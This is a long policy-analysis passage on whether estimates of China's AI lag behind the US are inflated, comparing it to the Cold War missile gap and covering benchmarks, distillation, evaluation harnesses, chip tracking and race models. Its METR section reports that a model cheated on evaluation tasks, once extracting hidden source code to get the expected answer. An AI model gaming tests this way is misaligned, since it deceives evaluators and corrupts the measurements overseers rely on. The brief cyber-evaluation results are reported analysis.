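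Other officials gave no number. In January 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot", although experts told PolitiFact that China was only months behind. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment that March called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. That phrase ranks China but does not specify how far behind it is, so later evidence could hardly show that the estimate was too high or too low.

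The more careful estimates come from testing the models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the lag at about eight months.

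In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced the model Kimi K3. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Within a week CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the best American models.

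| Date | Who made the estimate | What it compared | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and June 2025 | Sacks | Models | 3–6 months |
| June 2025 | White House | Chips | 1–2 years |
| 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| January 2026 | Trump | Not stated | "A lot" |
| March 2026 | Intelligence agencies | Countries | Not stated as a number |
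| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| June 2026 | Sacks | Not stated | 6–9 months |
| July 2026 | Axios | Kimi K3, citing a ranking for web design code | Almost none |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 on cyberattacks | Large, not given in months |

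### Why the estimates disagree

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 differ by six months, although they describe the same model in the same month. CAISI treats AI models like students and test problems like exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the observed results, assuming that:

chance of solving the problem = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

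On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a problem that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. But the gap varied greatly from test to test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics competition (public) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
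| Repairing real software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (built by CAISI from a public collection) | 71% | 32% |

The models scored almost equally on easy public tests, where both were already near the maximum score. Companies may also have trained their models on public problems, deliberately or not, which would raise their scores without making the models more capable. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. But it also had to choose how to weight the subjects, and it gave five of them equal weight. On mathematics alone, DeepSeek hardly lagged.

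Scores for a single model can be very imprecise, so an average over many models is more reliable than the score of the latest one. Epoch AI gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a score of 145, with a margin of error from about 140 to 153. The bottom of that range is roughly where DeepSeek's R1 had been in January, and the top is above GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December. The range covers about half of the progress from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2.

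Another difficulty is that the same gap in scores can convert into different numbers of months. Epoch AI also compares closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points on its index. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Four months and eight months can both be right because the top score rises in jumps. Just after a big jump, a model can be many points behind even though its score would have been the highest in the world a few months earlier.

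This four-month lag is for open-weight models, which are not all Chinese and do not include every Chinese model. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. But Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the figure suggests that China's lag may have been shorter in 2026 than CAISI's test of one DeepSeek model implies.

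All these tests compare released models, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If American companies waited four months to release a model and Chinese companies waited one, a lag of eight months between released models would mean a lag of 11 months between the best models each side had. These waiting times are invented, but an outsider would need to know the real ones to estimate the true gap.

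The American lead looks larger in money and computing power than in the models themselves. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He still put the lag between models at only "several months or more". So Trump's "by a lot" may have been a fair description of the lead in computing power, even though Sacks's "very close race" was fair about models.

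Chinese models do better on measures of use and cost. Chan reported that developers had downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, a site where companies share open models. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. CEPA, a Washington research organisation, warns that "an artful selection" from the many available statistics "can present whatever story one wants".

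None of these figures measures what armed forces can do with AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. A former American defence official told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that a three-month lead in models could disappear quickly if the other side was better at using AI for military purposes. That is plausible, but unless analysts say how they would measure military use, they can use this argument to describe China as a grave threat however its models score.

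### What Kimi K3 could do

The case that Kimi K3 had caught up rested partly on a ranking by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, in which it beat the best American models at writing code for the visible part of websites. It also came third overall on an independent index. Its maker, Moonshot AI, published results on 35 tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that Kimi K3 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Even by Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 had not caught up with the best American model.

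Kimi K3 did much worse at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while Kimi K3 did this with none. The models also attempted a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

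The testers called these results preliminary, and they based their overall score for Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most that each model could do. Criminals would face those safeguards, but Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks, so they might get more help from Kimi K3 even though it is the weaker model.

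Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. A rival's capabilities can rise rapidly even while it stays eight months behind. An official who warned in July 2026 that Chinese models were becoming dangerous would have had good evidence, even though the claim that they had caught up went too far.

### Learning from American models

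Chinese companies got part of their ability from American models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation on a huge scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. The agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), said the companies had sent millions of requests since at least late 2024, hiding where they came from, and had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

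They also judged that distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Chan had told Congress in April that such campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to original methods that Chinese researchers had published and American researchers recognised as real advances. The number of tokens is not enough to determine how much distillation contributed, because a few billion would be a small share of the trillions that frontier models learn from, but well-chosen examples of reasoning can teach a model far more than ordinary text.

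The disagreement affects how worried Americans should be, because a company that depends on copying needs a better model to copy from. It can follow closely but will struggle to overtake. If distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, a short lag makes China look more able to take the lead than it is. Officials who warn of both copying and an imminent Chinese lead should explain how a company that relies on copying would get ahead.

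The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The low figure had made Chinese companies look remarkably efficient. Part of DeepSeek's reputation may therefore have rested on a claim that suited the rival, as the Soviet Union's reputation for missile strength rested partly on Khrushchev's claims.

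### What Chinese leaders want

A short lag would be more alarming if China's government were trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, and some Americans believe whoever builds it will gain a lasting military advantage. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He also advised the head of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the Pentagon.

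There is some evidence that China is racing to develop AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. American intelligence agencies wrote in their 2025 threat assessment that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

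But a country can want to lead in AI without making AGI its goal. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and schools. Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI programme, AI Plus, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The Cipher Brief likewise describes Chinese AI companies as commercial rivals with very different businesses. One makes about 70 per cent of its revenue from customers abroad.

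China has not concentrated its computing power, which is fairly good evidence that the state has not been running an AI race so far, for the same reason that the absence of construction workers was evidence against a Soviet crash programme in 1960. It is weaker evidence about what China would do with more chips. American export controls limit its supply, and Chinese officials may emphasise practical uses partly because they lack the chips for anything else.

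Liu thinks American officials have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. Team B made the same charge, known as mirror-imaging, against the CIA. But anyone confident that Beijing will never pursue AGI could be as wrong as the analysts of the 1960s who thought Moscow would not try to match the American missile force.

American policy may also change what China wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it is. Something similar has already happened with computer chips. Chan credits two waves of American restrictions with pushing China's effort to make its own chips "into high gear", and compares that effort to the Manhattan Project.

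### How companies used the race

Liu's article draws on a then-forthcoming study she wrote with the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They examined how technology companies had used the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

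The study traces the argument back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill requiring safety tests, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI".

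Defence contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CEPA puts American private investment in AI at roughly three times China's, so Wang and CEPA may have counted different kinds of spending. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

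Other research supports the finding that companies relied on this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told the government when it asked for advice on an AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also wrote of a global competition. According to the study by Liu and her colleagues, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

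Anthropic wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called such limits misguided and argued that America would win the AI race by selling its technology to the world. Each position suited the company that held it, although Anthropic's leaders may believe that powerful AI in Chinese hands would be dangerous.

The study gives better evidence that companies used the race as an argument than that the argument worked. Its striking examples don't establish how often companies used other arguments, or whether a law failed because of this one. Congress might have raised military spending on AI without any lobbying. Officials also seem to have believed in the race themselves. Biden's senior advisers privately told Axios reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*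 (2025). Off-the-record remarks to reporters are weaker evidence than a private memo, but they suggest that the fear was more than a public performance.

One of the study's co-authors edits Transformer, whose main funder also paid for two research centres that, by Liu's account, helped to shape Biden's policy of restricting chips. Liu discloses this connection, and the funding does not seem to have softened her conclusions, since she criticises those centres too.

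Sacks based a weak argument on a fair estimate of the lag. No one can work out from a lead of six to nine months how much a given regulation would slow American companies. In *An open letter to David Sacks* (July 2026), Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason. To defend his position, Sacks would need to estimate how many months a particular rule would delay American companies.

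### Another missile gap?

Several writers have compared fears of Chinese AI to the missile gap. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used that episode to warn against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to develop a military technology because it wrongly thinks it is in a desperate race. The article recommended that governments gather more intelligence before deciding whether to sprint, and did not claim that every sprint is a mistake.

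The missile gap is most comparable to claims about Chinese intentions, because it also grew out of American assumptions about what a rival wanted. The original Manhattan Project is another comparable case. Its founders feared a German atomic bomb, but Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was far from having one.

The missile gap is a poor comparison for estimates of Chinese models. People who believed in the gap thought the Soviet Union was ahead, or soon would be, by hundreds of missiles that did not exist. Most American estimates since 2024 have put China behind, and they concern real models that can be tested. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers, while nobody in Washington in 1960 could test a Soviet missile. The government's own testers have also tended to reduce alarm. They had some reason to, because an administration that claims to be winning will welcome findings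 that China is far behind, but the British institute that shared the work on Kimi K3 had less to gain from such findings.

### Which claims look inflated

Altman's reported claim in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" is the clearest case of inflation, if the account is accurate, because the officials who heard it apparently found nothing to support it. Helberg's statement in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI also went beyond the public evidence if he meant the government and not just a few companies. The report that Kimi K3 had nearly erased the American lead was based on strong results in some areas, which did not prove equality in all of them.

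Sacks's estimates of China's lag in AI do not look inflated. His estimate of three to six months was at the short end of the range Epoch AI measured, and his estimate of six to nine months was close to CAISI's figure of eight months. Warnings about distillation and the hacking ability of Chinese models also rest on solid evidence. The 2025 threat assessment's description of Beijing's aim for 2030 went only a little further than China's own plan.

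It may soon become clear how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, which the agencies have urged American companies to detect and block. If the American companies succeed and the agencies were right, the Chinese lag should grow noticeably within a year or two, whereas Chan's view implies a smaller change. Nobody can yet say how well either country's armed forces use AI, or whether Beijing would pursue AGI if it had enough chips. If Beijing suddenly began gathering the country's best chips and researchers in one project, that would be strong evidence that it had decided to pursue AGI, but American officials would then have to consider whether their own warnings had contributed to the decision.

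## Whether opacity makes inflation worse for AI

American and British testers could check the claims made for Kimi K3 within a week because they could run the model themselves. They cannot do the same for unreleased Chinese models or for secret military uses of AI, which is a reason to expect more threat inflation about AI than about missiles.

Opacity may make threat inflation worse for AI. Analysts can't measure an AI model's ability by counting objects in photographs, as they could with missile silos, and planners who are less sure of a rival's strength prepare for a stronger one. Some also believe that the first country to build very advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage, so they think an underestimate could be fatal. Many of the people who understand the technology best work for companies that sell it. Models also improve so quickly that an estimate may be out of date before anyone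 can check it.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make part of this case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that existing assessments of it are imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems, and both might go to war expecting to win.

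But a government that wrongly expects to win has underestimated its rival. Rendall and his colleagues show why opacity could make errors larger in either direction. Those errors become threat inflation only if something else biases them towards overestimates.

### Evaluators with direct access

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and its private reasoning. METR wanted to find the model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

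METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. METR had put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes. The newer model's 11.3 hours is about four times as long, while the choice of scoring rule changes the newer model's result by a factor of about 24.

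Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, can also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to a model and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its private reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the second harness, it scored 96.7 per cent even with the reasoning setting at "none".

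OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model and test | Evaluator's choice | Results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software tasks | Cheating counts as failure, is left out, or counts as success | 11.3 hours, 71 hours, over 270 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | Standard harness, or OpenAI's settings | 13.3%, 38.3% |
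| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | Standard harness, or OpenAI's settings | 62.7%, 99.9% |

Both harnesses are useful. With the standard one, testers can compare every company's models under the same conditions. With the other, they can measure what a model can do when people use it as its maker intended. ARC Prize now reports both scores. But an American who tests a Chinese model with a generic harness may get a lower score than the model would get when used as intended, without realising it.

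AI capability is hard to observe from outside, and it also has no agreed unit of measurement. Soviet missile accuracy was hard to observe too, but everyone agreed that it meant distance from the target, so Soviet records could eventually settle the dispute. OpenAI's records could not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270, because someone would still have to decide how to treat the model's cheating.

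METR still used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. Evaluators may have good grounds for rejecting the most alarming possibility even when they cannot agree on a number.

Evaluators know much less about unreleased models than about released ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, assumes that outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. Carlos Perez, a director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has models that are not publicly available, so the real gap with America could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. An official who wants to raise alarm can mention only that the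 gap could be smaller.

### From uncertainty to worst-case plans

Suppose an American planner's best guess is that China's best models are eight months behind, and his uncertainty follows a bell curve. The table shows what he should prepare for if the standard deviation is two months or six. The figures are invented and based on the rule that a planner who considers preparing too little nine times as bad as preparing too much should prepare for the 90th percentile.

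| Cost of underestimating China against overestimating it | Standard deviation of 2 months | Standard deviation of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 5.4 months behind | 0.3 months behind |
| 99 to 1 | 3.3 months behind | 6 months ahead |

Greater uncertainty and greater fear strengthen each other's effect on the plan. Raising the ratio from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 changes a well-informed planner's plan by about two months, but a poorly informed planner's by more than six months. At 99 to 1, the poorly informed planner prepares for a China that is ahead, although he believes it is well behind.

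An official can prepare for the worst case without inflating the threat. He inflates it if he tells Congress that China is six months ahead, and opacity makes such a claim harder to expose. If the evidence is consistent with China being anywhere from two to 14 months behind, an official who always says two can be wrong for years without anyone being able to show that he exaggerated. It is just as hard to show that an official who always says 14 is understating the threat.

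### Belief in a decisive lead

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the paper, the argument assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, which would require breaking a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Anyone who accepts this assumption has good reason to fear underestimating a rival, because there might be no chance to catch up.

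Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study such a belief with a mathematical model. Two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its performance k is its research capability minus s. Then:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

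The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 60 per cent of the time if m is 4 and about 88 per cent if m is 20.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and know it, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. The model then gives both a safety level of 2/m, as long as m is at least 2. At m = 4 the winner has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and at m = 20 a 90 per cent chance. Now suppose m is 4 and one state is far enough ahead to win 80 per cent of the time without taking any risk. It takes none, and although the other state takes large risks, the overall chance of disaster falls to about 14 per cent. A leading state that overestimates its rival, and so believes the two are level, would give up safety unnecessarily.

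Emery-Xu and his colleagues find that revealing each side's capabilities usually makes the race safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. In a highly decisive race, however, accurate estimates of a rival can make the race more dangerous, because states that discover they are evenly matched cut safety drastically.

An experiment with people suggests the same thing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind led them to take more risks. A government that overestimates its rival will more often think it is behind. But each player's risks affected only that player, and a government might act more cautiously if a disaster would harm everyone.

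These results weaken the case for worst-case planning as much as they explain it. The size of a plan depends on the ratio between the harm from underestimating a rival and the harm from overestimating one, and the belief in a decisive lead raises both. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state, a rival may go to war to stop the project, and losing control of the system could destroy its owner. If both harms become ten times as large, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 and the planner should prepare for exactly what he prepared for before. The belief justifies a larger plan only if it raises the harm from falling behind by a larger factor than the harm from racing unnecessarily.

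Uncertainty may also encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country that might race confidently if it knew what superintelligence requires. When this is uncertain, neither side can be sure of winning. If racing also carries a serious risk of catastrophe, which the model sets at 15 per cent, both sides may decide that an uncertain chance of winning isn't worth it. This depends on officials taking the risk of catastrophe as seriously as the threat from their rival.

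### When the experts sell the product

The Air Force produced the first estimates of Soviet bombers while seeking money to counter them. AI companies are in a similar position because they know more than anyone else about the most capable models and profit from what people believe about those models.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on information it had not made public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

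The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how a seller can choose among valid results. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 per cent. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, describes how journalists compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different, standard harness. TNW admitted making the same comparison in its own coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

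When American companies exaggerate their own models, Americans who believe them will probably underestimate China by comparison, while foreign analysts may mistake the sales claims for estimates of American power. Some American companies have had separate reasons to make Americans overestimate China, such as opposing a regulation or seeking a contract. Chinese companies also gain customers by making their models look good, so a government that relies on their published results will tend to overestimate Chinese capability.

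A seller's evidence can be accurate even when the seller stands to gain from it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to complain about the standard harness, but the harness did discard the model's reasoning after every move, and ARC Prize now publishes results without that restriction.

### Estimates that go out of date

With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. An analyst who wrote in July 2026 that the best OpenAI model scored 7.8 per cent would have been correct at the time but badly out of date by September. ARC Prize itself had expected models to keep needing more moves than people to learn a new game, but with OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

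These errors were underestimates. If a rival keeps improving, an old estimate of its strength will usually be too low, so fast progress does not by itself cause threat inflation. It could do so indirectly if analysts know their figures are old and add a generous allowance for progress since then. To do that, they have to guess how fast the rival is improving, as the agencies did when they projected Soviet missile forces years ahead.

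Fast progress also exposes some errors sooner. Nobody could fully check Team B's forecast of 500 Backfire bombers for more than seven years, but a forecast of what Chinese companies' next models will do can usually be checked within a year. The danger is that nobody will check it, because by the time a model's test results come in, officials and journalists may be arguing about a newer one, and the person who exaggerated the old one may face no consequences.

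### What chips and buildings reveal

AI is partly countable. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how well outsiders can track these inputs, reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

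Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. Analysts in 1957 had no such limit for Soviet missiles, since they could not tell how many the factories had built. The chip industry is also unusually easy to watch, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

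A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that is visible to satellites. An automated search of satellite images found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A data centre with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or supermarket from above, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might succeed in hiding a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though 100,000 would be difficult. They add that the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

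The limit also becomes less useful each year. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that AI chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. If that continued for three years, a 10-megawatt building could do about four times as much computing as it can now while looking the same from space. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

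Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to hide. That is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings as long as the project needs a large share of a country's chips. Katzke and Futerman's claim would stop being true if better algorithms let a much smaller facility do the same work.

An analyst can use a count of a rival's chips to estimate the most computing it can do, but not how much capability it gets from each unit of computing. Suppose capability depends on the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently researchers use them. The analyst's estimate of the number has a spread of 0.2, in the sense used for missile estimates, and the estimate of efficiency has a spread of 0.8. If the errors are independent, the combined spread is 0.82, and a perfect count of the chips would reduce it only to 0.80. In this invented example, better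 satellites would barely improve the estimate of capability, just as analysts could not tell from exact counts of Soviet silos where the warheads would land.

Tests of released models set a lower bound on estimates, because if a Chinese model passes a test, China can do at least that much. Counting chips sets a loose upper bound. An estimate outside these bounds is wrong, however worried its author is. Analysts can still disagree about where capability lies between the bounds, and that range is widest for a secret government project that releases nothing.

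### Leaks, competitors and complacency

People who work on AI reveal more than Soviet missile engineers did, because many publish their methods and change employers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk to an investigator. A government that wanted secrecy could stop its researchers publishing and restrict their travel. The objection is therefore strongest while AI remains mostly commercial, but Rendall and his colleagues expect a race to make it more secretive. A sudden fall in publications would be an ambiguous warning, since a company might stop publishing to protect its profits.

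Companies also have reason to challenge each other's claims. A firm that loses customers to a rival's model will look for tests on which that model does badly. This is a better check than competition between the American armed services was, because customers can try the models themselves. It works less well for claims about China, because American companies may all benefit if Congress believes that China is about to overtake them, although they disagree about which policies should follow.

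Opacity can also make people complacent. Rendall and his colleagues suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This could lead them to underestimate the risk that AI escapes human control, though it might also make them less likely to attack a rival's project. Analysts similarly underestimated a capability they could not see when they missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. If a secret Chinese project would be small, failing to find one would do little to settle an argument between alarmed and relaxed officials.

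### How American AI looks from China

Little public evidence shows how Chinese officials estimate American AI. These officials can read American companies' announcements and pay to use many of the models, but they can't download the best American models and examine them as American testers can examine China's open-weight models. If opacity encourages high estimates, Chinese analysts should overestimate American AI more than Americans overestimate Chinese AI.

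Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A cautious Chinese planner might take this as a statement of American intentions, even though Amodei does not speak for the US government.

China's behaviour is mixed evidence of what Beijing believes about AI. According to The Cipher Brief, the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing steered its large technology firms away from them to support Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought the next few months would decide the future would probably have taken the chips, though it might also have feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was willing to hold serious talks on AI because America was in the lead, but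 this is an American official's account and it flatters America, so it proves little about Beijing's views.

### Proposed checks

Independent evaluation would help most if the evaluator could choose the tests and publish without the company's approval, except to protect trade secrets. The evaluator should also publish the results under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did. A reader who saw only 11.3 hours or only 270 hours would have been misled about how much METR knew. Testers comparing countries should run every model both with a common harness and with its developer's recommended settings. If China is eight months behind under one method and three months behind under the other, policymakers should hear both figures.

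Governments could test models jointly as well as separately. An American institute and a British one have already tested Chinese models together, but testing with China would be harder because each side would worry about showing its rival how to improve. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the researcher Eric Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which rivals verify certain facts about each other's systems without revealing sensitive details. One side might, for example, keep its model but let the other confirm that the model cannot carry out a particular attack. Both sides would need to trust the testing equipment, and the results would cover only models they had agreed to submit.

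Compute verification could address part of that weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections, supplier records and whistleblower programmes, and notes that some of these methods would work even if a country split its project among small sites. Tracking through software on the chips is less dependable, because current chips probably can't resist tampering by a capable government. Verification would put a tighter upper limit on estimates of a rival's AI capability, but it would not reveal how good the rival's algorithms were.

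Governments also need better intelligence on the rival before they commit themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any state project to build artificial general intelligence devote significant resources to finding out how advanced China's AI is. It suggests monitoring data centres' electricity use, tracking how far chip smuggling undermines export controls, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. The paper argues that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past and that a false belief in a close race could lead a project to take catastrophic risks. But a unit inside the project would depend on the race for its budget, so the government should give the work to an organisation that would keep its funding even if it found there was no race.

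Two opposing teams, of the kind that the 1976 exercise lacked, could then examine the same evidence on China. This method suits AI better than it suited Soviet bombers. Each team could give a probability for each range of scores that the next Chinese models might get on a test no company had seen. Because several important models appear every year, the government could learn within a year or two which team forecast better. It could not score predictions about secret military systems this way, and the team that was better at predicting test scores might not be better at predicting those systems.

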